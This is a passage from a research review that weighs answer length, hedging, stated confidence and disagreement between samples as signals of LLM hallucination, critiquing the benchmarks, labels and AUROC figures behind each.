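Even the 0.789 may mostly reflect differences between the models. The sixth model, BiomedCLIP, reports findings from a fixed list instead of writing free text, and its replies to this prompt averaged only 128 characters. The error rates imply that it produced about two thirds of all the error-free diagnoses. Length could therefore score well just by separating BiomedCLIP from the other five. On the yes-or-no questions, Qwen2-VL made the most errors, although three of the other models wrote more.

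For individual models, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, but those figures combine all three prompts. None of the AUROCs holds both the model and the prompt fixed. The labels also cover more than fabrication. A program looked for 12 kinds of finding in each reply and counted both false findings and missed real ones as errors, so a reply could count as a hallucination because it left something out.

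*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings, with one answer in each pair faithful to the filing and the other not. The unfaithful answers averaged 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the faithful ones.

These answers come from PHANTOM, a benchmark in which Llama-3.3-70B generated both the faithful and the unfaithful versions. The unfaithful answers therefore show how that model writes a false answer for a test set, not what a model writes when it tries to answer but lacks the information. The formats also differ, since a quarter of the faithful answers have at most two words, while the shortest unfaithful one has 28. Chen and colleagues warn that a detector could use this difference without consulting the filing. The length gap in PHANTOM is weak evidence about fabrications that models produce without being asked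 to.

### Longer reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can be far longer than the answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong solutions on six sets of mathematics problems and found that longer solutions were more often wrong, most clearly above 10,000 tokens.

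Difficulty is a more likely explanation for this trend than the models running out of space. Hard problems need longer solutions and also produce more errors, and the comparison doesn't hold difficulty fixed. The software cut solutions off at about 32,000 tokens, and those near the limit were almost always wrong, but the trend also held for shorter solutions that the models had finished. A long solution may still warn a reader who can't judge how hard the problem is, though it would be a sign of a hard problem rather than an invented fact.

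Estimates of how well length predicts wrong answers vary widely. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one across four sets of questions. Right and wrong traces still overlapped so much in length that the paper describes length as useful for comparing groups of answers but not enough to judge a single one.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports much better separation on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Output length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. The average was 0.872 for models trained to reason and 0.878 for the others, although the researchers had predicted a stronger link for the reasoning models. However, length carried over to new material worse than any other signal in the study. Its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 for all eight models on a benchmark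 to which the researchers had not fitted it.

Longer reasoning can also go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) asked models to identify causes and effects in a passage. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on average in the quarter of cases where its reasoning was shortest and 0.58 in the quarter where it was longest. Most of the other models also did slightly better with longer reasoning, but only two showed a statistically significant correlation, and both correlations were below 0.2. Long reasoning can mean that the model failed to find a solution or that it worked through more of the material.

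### Summaries and the LongFact test

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers little evidence on whether longer summaries contain more unsupported statements. Human annotators marked such statements in summaries that ten models wrote of 66 passages. The researchers expected longer source passages to cause more errors, but some models made more errors with shorter ones. They also plotted error rates against summary length, but drew no conclusion from the plot and noted that models differ in how much they write.

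When summarising short passages, the models often added information that the passage didn't contain. Perhaps the passage had too little material for a summary of the usual length, and the model added content to reach that length. That would be another case of a format requiring content that the model doesn't have. *FaithBench* favours passages with summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about, so its error rates are not typical.

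A direct challenge to the idea that longer answers are worse comes from Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They used LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and added a request for a certain length and a numbered structure. The smaller request was for about 180 words on three aspects of the subject, and the larger one for about 750 words on ten. The table shows the share of answers that the researchers' method labelled as hallucinated:

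| Model | Original prompt | About 180 words requested | About 750 words requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 83.6% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8% | 14.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 92.9% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

The base model doesn't follow such requests, and its error rate barely changed. The other two models' longest answers had the lowest error rates, the opposite of what the arithmetic above predicts.

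The labels are the main reason for doubt. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole, without looking anything up. It agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time on TruthfulQA, but the researchers point out that this doesn't establish its accuracy on LongFact. TruthfulQA's answers are short, and a judge that gives one verdict on 750 words could easily miss a wrong date.

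The claim-by-claim results for GPT-4o suggest that GPT-5 mini missed some errors. The 140 subjects other than people in that study came from part of LongFact, and 3.1% of the claims in the 500-word descriptions of them were false. If each description contains 50 claims and the errors are independent, about 79% of the descriptions contain at least one error. Mistral-Nemo-12B is much smaller than most of its competitors and wrote still longer answers, so it seems unlikely that only 7% of them had any error. GPT-5 mini probably passed many answers that were mostly right but contained some errors.

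The request changed the structure as well as the length, so either could have affected the content. Fujikawa and Sato warn against comparing these rates with those for the original prompt. The test still shows that the wording of a request can change measured error rates far more than the few percentage points Zhao and colleagues found for length.

### Is detail itself a warning sign?

Within an answer, errors are more common in specific details than in other words. *HalluEntity* (2025) labelled true and false parts of biographies written by ChatGPT. Named entities (names, places, dates and similar items) often had error rates above 30%, compared with 18.2% for the rest of the text. People's names were an exception at 13.4%, probably because the prompt already gave the subject's name.

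We would expect specific claims to be wrong more often than vague ones even if the model never invented anything on purpose, because they can be wrong in more ways. Readers can therefore check the most specific parts of an answer first. But a false biography doesn't necessarily contain more names and dates than a true one, because both need them.

A false answer also doesn't have to contain much false detail. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) is a collection of 4,000 answers in Arabic, of which 1,789 contain errors. About 78% of these have only one false passage, and the median false passage is six words long. Excess detail does occur, since one of the collection's error categories covers details more specific than the evidence allows. But most of the text around an error can look the same as the text of a correct answer.

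Numbers give a rough measure of detail in the financial answers. Chen and colleagues found at least one digit in 71.1% of the unfaithful answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones, a very small difference given how much longer the unfaithful answers were. If every word were equally likely to include a digit, and 67% of 35-word answers had one, about 91% of 76.5-word answers would have one too. The unfaithful answers may therefore have contained fewer numbers per word. This estimate is crude because the lengths varied widely and many of the shortest faithful answers could have been just a number.

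The claim that fabricated answers are often more detailed than true ones therefore has little direct support. None of these studies compares the number of specific details in spontaneous fabrications with the number in true answers to similar questions. True answers could instead be more detailed, since a model has more true details to offer about a subject it has learned well. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that fabricated answers can be just as detailed as true ones, and that detail is therefore not a sign of knowledge.

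### How length affects readers

Readers tend to see length as a reason to trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers varied the length of the explanations that language models wrote for their answers and measured how confident readers were in each answer. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

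Suppose a reader is 70% confident in right answers and 60% confident in wrong ones. If longer explanations raise these figures to 80% and 70%, the gap is still only ten points, but the reader trusts the wrong answers more. Longer answers contain more claims, and checking them might well expose an error, but if the reader doesn't check, the added text only makes the answer more persuasive.

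## Why do made-up answers carry so few hedges?

Most made-up answers contain no hedge, such as "I think" or "possibly", that could prompt a reader to check them. Some people claim that made-up answers contain fewer hedges than true ones, which would make a confident tone a warning sign. Others claim that both contain about as many hedges, so tone would not help a reader tell them apart.

In the five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested, tone was a weak sign of whether an answer was right. Hedges were about twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, but three quarters of the wrong answers had none.

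Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested larger models. They paid people to rate how confident various hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to predict the ratings. The program scored each answer by its wording alone. The table gives the AUROC of these scores, first with a plain prompt and then with one that asked the model to hedge when uncertain:

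| Model | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 → 0.70 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

With the plain prompt, eight of the nine figures are above 0.5, so wrong answers usually sounded a little less confident than right ones. The exception is gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. Even these small differences may come partly from refusals rather than hedges, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as an answer with zero confidence. Refusals could explain much of GPT-5 mini's 0.76.

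These studies suggest that made-up answers contain slightly more hedges than true ones, but the difference is too small for a reader to rely on. This evidence is indirect, because the studies compare wrong answers with right ones rather than made-up answers with answers based on knowledge.

### The 34% figure

According to a widely repeated figure, which seems to contradict these results, models are 34% more likely to use confident words such as "definitely" and "certainly" when they are wrong than when they are right. People often credit the figure to MIT, but no primary study with this result has been found. Yaseen's DEV Community post, *Your AI Sounds Most Confident Right Before It's Wrong*, gives the figure without a source and mentions MIT only in connection with Thermometer, a tool for correcting overconfidence. MIT researchers do study confident errors, and MIT News' *A better method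 for identifying overconfident LLMs* describes a way of detecting them, which is different from counting confident words.

Even if the figure were correct, it would be little help in judging a single answer. If 5% of right answers contained a confident word, 6.7% of wrong ones would, and checking for such words would have an AUROC of about 0.51. If the share among right answers were 50%, the AUROC would still be below 0.6. An answer can also lack hedges without containing any confident words, as in "He was born in 1929".

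*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a test in which GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models answered multiple-choice questions and expressed in words how sure they were. The models expressed certainty more often than doubt, and on average 47% of their high-confidence answers were wrong. This figure alone doesn't show that confident wording was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. That would also require the error rate of the less confident answers.

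### Do hedges follow the disagreement between samples?

A right-or-wrong label doesn't show whether a model was guessing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, therefore compared hedges with cross-sample disagreement. For an answer that makes one claim, their score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

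Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence, in this formula, is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict the claim. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two. Suppose a model states flatly that Kalai was born on 3 July, and 15 of the 20 samples give other dates. Its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.25, so the answer scores 0.25. If the model had written "possibly 3 July", and readers took that to mean a 40% chance, the answer would have scored 0.85.

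To compare models, Yona and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence, averaged the scores in each band, and then averaged the bands. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores about 0.5, even if its samples usually agree.

The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, all now several generations old. When simply asked for a one-sentence answer, they used almost no hedges and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped somewhat. Gemini Ultra got the best score, 0.70 on PopQA, but reached only 0.59 on questions from real Google searches. The models often hedged when their samples agreed and answered without hedging when their samples disagreed.

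A score between 0.5 and 0.75 doesn't prove that a model hedges in the right places. A model that attached "possibly" to every answer would score about 0.75 if readers took the word to mean 50%, because 50% is only 25 percentage points away from the ten bands on average. The measure also treats agreement as confidence even when the samples are wrong. If a model wrongly named baseball as Masahito Noto's sport in all 20 samples, answering "baseball" without a hedge would get a perfect score.

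*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each set. Even the higher scores were below what a model would get by adding "possibly" to every answer. Longer prompts that told models to reflect on their own uncertainty improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Some methods designed to match confidence to accuracy reduced faithfulness, and one lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13.

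### Where the flat style might come from

One likely cause is the text that models learn from. An encyclopedia normally gives a person's birthplace without "I think", because the writer has looked it up. A model learns this style more easily than it learns the facts, so it can state a birthplace, or a date in a biography, without a hedge even when it has to guess.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The training experiments described below show that models learn to hedge from examples, so it is plausible that they also learn not to hedge from examples that contain no hedges. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on reference texts with more or fewer hedges, but none of these studies did this.

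Later training may remove hedges that a model would otherwise use. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers make the model more likely to give the kind people prefer. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. If raters tend to choose the more assertive answer, the model being trained will learn to leave out hedges even when it lacks the fact.

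Some evidence in *MetaFaith* fits this account. For each model, Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between how decisive its answers sounded and how much its samples agreed. The correlation was 0.65 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and −0.09 for the version tuned to follow instructions. The developers of Tulu 3 8B released a version from each stage of training. Its correlation was 0.40 after training on example answers, −0.08 after preference training, and 0.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

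However, Qwen2.5-7B's correlation was only 0.14 before instruction tuning and 0.05 after, so there was little correlation to lose. The correlations also compare averages over whole sets of questions, not individual answers. And when prompted to hedge, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was more faithful than the base version (0.60 against 0.53). Preference training might make a model less likely to hedge unprompted but better at following a request to hedge.

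None of this directly shows that raters dislike hedges. In 83% of comparisons in the same study, human judges preferred answers written with the longer prompts to answers written after a simple request to hedge. People evidently don't object to every expression of doubt, and may care where a model expresses it.

### How test scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues emphasise another incentive, the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing never scores worse on average than admitting ignorance. Even a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of about 0.003.

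The effect is larger when a model can narrow down the possibilities. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses gets about 64 points and gives about 36 false answers, while the one that answers "I don't know" gets 60 points and gives none. If developers select models by test score, they will choose the one that guesses.

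Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include explicit confidence targets, as PPC Land's *New research explains why language models hallucinate* reports. A penalty for wrong answers can enforce such a target. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for a guess is:

expected score = p − k × (1 − p)

This is above 0 only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a guess is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The guesser in the example would finish with 64 − 3 × 36 = −44 points, compared with 60 for the other model.

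This argument explains missing refusals better than missing hedges. "I think it was 1987" still contains an answer, and a human grader would probably give it the same mark as "1987", so the model would have no reason to add or remove the hedge. But if an automatic grader requires an exact match with the reference answer, the hedged version fails even when the year is right. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had to relax this rule for their own tests and accept any reply that contained the reference answer.

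The three explanations are compatible, and none of these studies measures how much each contributes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, which found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. All three explanations predict this finding, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Could true answers contain more hedges?

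Someone who has studied a subject usually knows its exceptions and disputes. A historian asked when the University of Oxford was founded might reply that there is no clear date, but that teaching existed there in some form by 1096. A person inventing an answer would more likely give a single year. A model might behave similarly, because it can repeat the complications it has seen in text about a well-documented subject but has none to repeat about a fact it invented.

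This is a hypothesis, and none of the studies here measured it. If it is right, fabrications should contain fewer hedges than true answers, but Sadi and colleagues found the opposite. The usual test questions are badly suited to checking it, though. Yona and colleagues excluded ambiguous questions and kept those with one correct answer, because they wanted to study the model's uncertainty rather than uncertainty in the subject. That removes many of the questions where a model that knew the subject would have something to qualify.

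A fair test would compare true and invented answers about equally complicated subjects. It would also have to distinguish "I'm not sure about the date" from "historians disagree about the date", which also sounds tentative but can be a sign of knowledge.

### Teaching a model to hedge

Since late 2025, researchers have reported that training models to hedge works better than simply asking them to. Eikema and colleagues trained three open models on the models' own answers, after adding hedges that matched the disagreement between samples. They drew ten answers to each PopQA question and checked how many of the others contradicted each one. They then chose a hedge from a table, such as "possible" for an agreement of 40% to 55%, "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and "certain" above 90%. Another language model worked the hedge into the sentence, and the method needed no reference answers.

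On new PopQA questions, the faithfulness of OLMo2 13B was 0.52 with a plain prompt, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets.

A score of 0.78 is weak evidence on its own, because always writing "possibly" scores 0.75. The sample answers are more convincing because their hedges vary. The trained model wrote that it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*, which he did. It also wrote "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The method produces this odd kind of answer because when the model's guesses are scattered, each one has a low probability, including the one it gives.

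Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, first trained models to write a confidence figure for each sentence, with a higher reward when the figure was close to the sentence's agreement across samples. The models also had to predict what share of their figures would be close. If 80% were close and a model predicted 60%, its prediction scored 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)², or 0.96. Among answers with above-average figures, training gave more weight to those with better predictions. Another language model then replaced the figures with hedges that suited the text and the reader.

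Training on one dataset reportedly improved results across ten tasks without reducing accuracy. The extra weighting improved results by up to 63% compared with standard reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the hedges to those of the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that chooses hedges to match a separate estimate of confidence. The hedges can only be as good as that estimate, and the most robust estimate tested came from comparing repeated samples.

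A hedge produced in these ways largely summarizes disagreement between samples. With a trained model, the reader gets this information from one reply, because the developer did the repeated sampling in advance. But if the model gives the same false answer in every sample, this training will teach it to call that answer certain.

### Inviting doubt in the prompt

Users can ask a model to hedge, even though they can't retrain it. In all nine comparisons by Tao and colleagues, such requests made the wording a better guide to errors, raising the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.19. Part of the gain may come from refusals. When Yona and colleagues asked for hedges, the share of questions that models declined to answer rose from 1% to 10%. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect on errors that no rewording corrected. Permission to reply "I don't know" reduced confident errors of this kind from 36% to 4% of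 wrong answers.

Putting doubtful words into the model's answer is different from inviting it to express doubt. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, began the answer themselves with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be", and an old version of GPT-3 completed it. They then checked whether the completion matched the model's normal answer. The table shows how often it did on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts:

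| Opening words | Normal answer was right | Normal answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 88% | 45% |
| "It must be" | 83% | 33% |

Wrong answers changed much more often than right ones, and a doubtful opening revealed them no better than other openings did. The hedge carried no information because the researchers had written it. The useful sign was the change of answer, which is a form of disagreement. Sometimes the model turned a confident opening into a refusal, as in "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information."

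Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that many models gave more false information when a user sounded overly confident or asked for a short answer, The Decoder reports. Asking for a short answer may also leave less room for a hedge.

### What a hedge can still tell a reader

A hedge can be informative even when most wrong answers lack one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They considered that a model might use hedges consistently but differently from people, so that its "perhaps" could indicate high confidence. For each hedge, they averaged how much the samples agreed on sentences containing it, and did the same for sentences without a hedge.

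For most models, the hedges ranked in a similar order across sets of questions, but much of this consistency came from whether a sentence had a hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed the same for one small model. Whether a model hedges is therefore usually more informative than whether it uses "probably" or "perhaps".

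They also found that hedges associated with low agreement tended to match the model's uncertainty better, while those associated with high agreement seemed more automatic, as if the model used them regardless of how much the samples agreed. Well-placed hedges can also help readers. UC Irvine (2025) reports on a study, led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, which found that people generally overestimate how accurate models are and judge that accuracy better when the replies express uncertainty.

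Sadi and colleagues found spontaneous hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, these rates mean that an answer with a hedge has about a 60% chance of being wrong, while for an answer without one the chance falls only from 40% to 36%. A reader therefore has good reason to check a hedged answer but almost no extra reason to trust an unhedged one.

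## Which signal performs best when all are tested on the same answers?

A detector's AUROC depends on the model, the questions and the labels, so scores from separate studies can't show which signal works best. A fair comparison would test all four signals on the same answers with the same labels, but none of the studies below does this. They mostly compare disagreement between samples with either stated confidence or length, and they leave out hedging. Disagreement usually performs better, but the margin is modest and can disappear when a program compares the samples badly.

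### Stated confidence and answer frequency on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one short, undisputed answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Questions about such rarely mentioned facts are useful for studying fabrication. The researchers checked the calibration of GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller "mini" version of each, all now several generations old.

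Each model gave its best guess and a percentage for how confident it was. When the answers were grouped into 15 bands by that percentage, accuracy rose with stated confidence, but every model was consistently overconfident.

To measure frequency, they asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. Accuracy rose with frequency too, and for o1-preview the two roughly matched, so an answer that appeared in 60 of the 100 samples was right about 60% of the time. For this model, frequency was therefore better calibrated than stated confidence.

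OpenAI's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was wrong. This removed questions that those models always answered correctly but kept the ones they always got wrong, which makes any measure of confidence look too high. Exact string matching has the opposite effect on frequency. It lowers the measured frequency by counting "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. The plots show only calibration, so they don't establish which measure better separates right answers from wrong ones.

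### OpenHalDet: 17 datasets and four open models

Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark is the broadest comparison. It tests two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 17 datasets. Eight of the datasets cover question answering, and the rest cover tasks such as summarization, mathematics, coding and using software tools.

For each prompt, the model wrote a main answer and five samples at a temperature of 1. Every method that compares samples used the same five. GPT-4o-mini labelled the main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers left out the abstentions. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets:

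| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.660 | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction score | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Shared wording between samples | 0.710 | 0.657 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Average token probability | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| P(True) | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
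| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score beat stated confidence on three of the four models, and stated confidence beat semantic entropy on three of the four. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy used the same sampled replies, so the difference between them comes from how they compared and summarised those replies.

The gap between the sampling methods was wider in mathematics. For the two Llama models, semantic entropy scored 0.51 and 0.52, which is close to chance, while the contradiction score reached 0.81 and 0.77. Even a simple measure of shared wording scored 0.75 and 0.69, so the samples contained a useful signal that semantic entropy failed to capture. A likely reason is that whole solutions are hard to match by entailment, so semantic entropy may have put nearly every one in its own group.

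Stated confidence was weaker outside question answering. For Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged 0.580 over all 17 datasets, while the three methods that compare samples averaged 0.679 to 0.693. It scored 0.503 on the tool-use task. Results were less consistent for the larger models, and for Qwen3-8B stated confidence beat all three sampling methods on the tool-use task.

These results are only partly about fabrication. Just two of the eight question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, ask open questions without supplying a text or a list of options. In the others, a wrong answer often comes from misreading the text or picking the wrong option rather than inventing a fact.

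None of the more than 500 scores in the results table is below 0.5, although dozens are below 0.53. Chance alone should put some weak detectors below 0.5, so the researchers may have reversed any that fell there. For Qwen3-8B, average token probability and an entropy score based on five samples have identical results in four of the eight groups of tasks, which looks like a copying error. Differences of one or two points therefore deserve little weight.

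Sampling methods also take more computing time because they have to generate extra replies, whereas methods that reuse the main answer's token probabilities add very little. Li and colleagues found that the extra replies were less worthwhile for question answering than for reasoning and code.

### How stable is the ranking?

The order of the detectors can change from one model to the next. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested this on a small scale, using 200 TriviaQA questions for each of two compressed models with about 3 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B, a simple count of overlapping words came first, with an AUROC of 0.836, and semantic entropy came last, with 0.691. For Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first with 0.892, just ahead of word overlap at 0.873. Neither top detector was statistically distinguishable from the runners-up. Word overlap probably does well here because trivia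 answers are short.

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) reports that the model's own judgment performed better than agreement between five samples or semantic entropy. A self-evaluation score, in which the model rates its claims from 1 to 10, had an AUROC of 0.688, compared with 0.638 for agreement and 0.527 for semantic entropy.

HalluScan's design is too weak for these figures to be strong evidence. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. They got 93% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong, but only 2.5% (5 of 200 answers) on ARC-Challenge. Cherif pooled all 600 answers, so a detector could perform well just by rating TruthfulQA answers as more likely to be wrong than ARC answers, even if it couldn't find the errors within either set.

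Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors after seeing that they ran opposite to the expected direction. Without the reversal, semantic entropy would have scored 0.473. Another of the three, which checks claims against retrieved documents, scored 0.454 after the reversal, so reversing it seems to have lowered its pooled score.

Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations have a more consistent advantage. SAPLMA scored highest of the seven OpenHalDet detectors in the table for all four models. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, likewise found that such classifiers outperformed SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in five languages. But these classifiers require access to the model's activations and labelled answers for training. Those trained only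 on English answers did poorly in other languages.

### Can length compete with semantic entropy?

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes the strongest case for length. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without the passages that contain the answers). For each of about 11,600 questions, the model gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1 and ten samples at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the low-temperature answer was right.

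When the prompt contained no example answers, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral. With five examples in the prompt, it scored slightly higher. The comparison with length used the five-example prompts:

| Detector | Replies needed | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average token probability | One | 0.784 | 0.635 |
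| Length of the answer | One | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the samples | Several | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | Several | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length did surprisingly well for such a crude measure. But the best length score for each model requires repeated samples, so a reader couldn't calculate it from a single reply. Variation in length is also a form of disagreement, since a model that answers "1987" once and writes a paragraph the next time has given two different replies, even if both mean the same thing.

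The length of a single answer, which is the length signal a reader sees, scored 0.10 lower than semantic entropy for Llama and 0.04 lower for Mistral. Even against the length measure that did best on each dataset, semantic entropy scored higher in four of the six comparisons, tied in one, and scored 0.007 lower in the other.

*The Illusion of Progress* offers two explanations for why wrong answers are longer. Models may elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and early errors may lead to further ones. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations. The prompt asked for concise answers, so a right answer might be a single name, while a refusal such as "I don't have any information about that person" needs a full sentence.

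Length could score close to the reported AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.693 even if wrong guesses were the same length as right answers. If 35% of the "hallucinations" are refusals, and refusals are longer than all other answers, length has an AUROC of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5, or about 0.68. The actual share of refusals may be much smaller, but a fair test of length would leave them out, as OpenHalDet does.

### How word-overlap labels inflate the scores

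Many earlier studies labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Its usual form is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers often label an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1), or 1. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or about 0.29, so it is labeled as wrong. No answer of six or more words can reach 0.3 if the reference is a single word.

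Such labels make length look like a sign of error. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length then has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the labels also count the 25 long right answers as wrong, all the answers still labeled right are short, while 50 of the 75 labeled wrong are long. The measured AUROC rises to 0.83, because the answer labeled wrong is longer in two thirds of the right-wrong pairs and the rest are ties.

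The same labels help any detector whose score rises with length. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal state varies between samples, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Semantic entropy correlated with length at 0.44 and 0.63, respectively.

Several detectors scored lower when GPT-4o-mini replaced ROUGE as the source of labels. Average token probability fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on NQ-Open. This is a 31% drop, though the paper gives it as 45.9% by dividing by the lower score. Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy's mean score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760.

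The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised a ROUGE-based AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

To check the labels, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong.

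ROUGE is normally better than the 40% figure suggests. The researchers deliberately chose answers on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini often disagreed, and all of them came from one model and one dataset. Across all three datasets, ROUGE's precision measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels was 73% for Llama and 63% for Mistral. ROUGE's labels are still poor, but most of them are correct.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors unrelated to a detector's scores add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but don't favour one detector over another. If the same factor affects both the labels and the detector's scores, the ranking becomes biased. Length is such a factor, because detectors based on an answer's total probability treat longer answers as less certain.

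One study compared eight detectors across four models and four datasets, using seven methods to label answers as correct or incorrect. Length looked competitive when the labels were based on shared words or the similarity of text encodings, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. On 450 answers that people also checked, the language-model judges agreed with the human labels better than the other labeling methods did.

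This conflicts less with *The Illusion of Progress* than it seems to. A signal can rank last and still do better than chance, and the length of a single answer also had the lowest score in that paper's comparison for Llama. The two studies also used different questions and models, and the treatment of refusals could explain part of the difference.

Switching to a language-model judge doesn't remove every shared bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model judges the answers and forms part of the detector, its mistakes can make the detector look better than it is. An answer's tone might also affect the model's judgment, which would distort a test of hedging or stated confidence.

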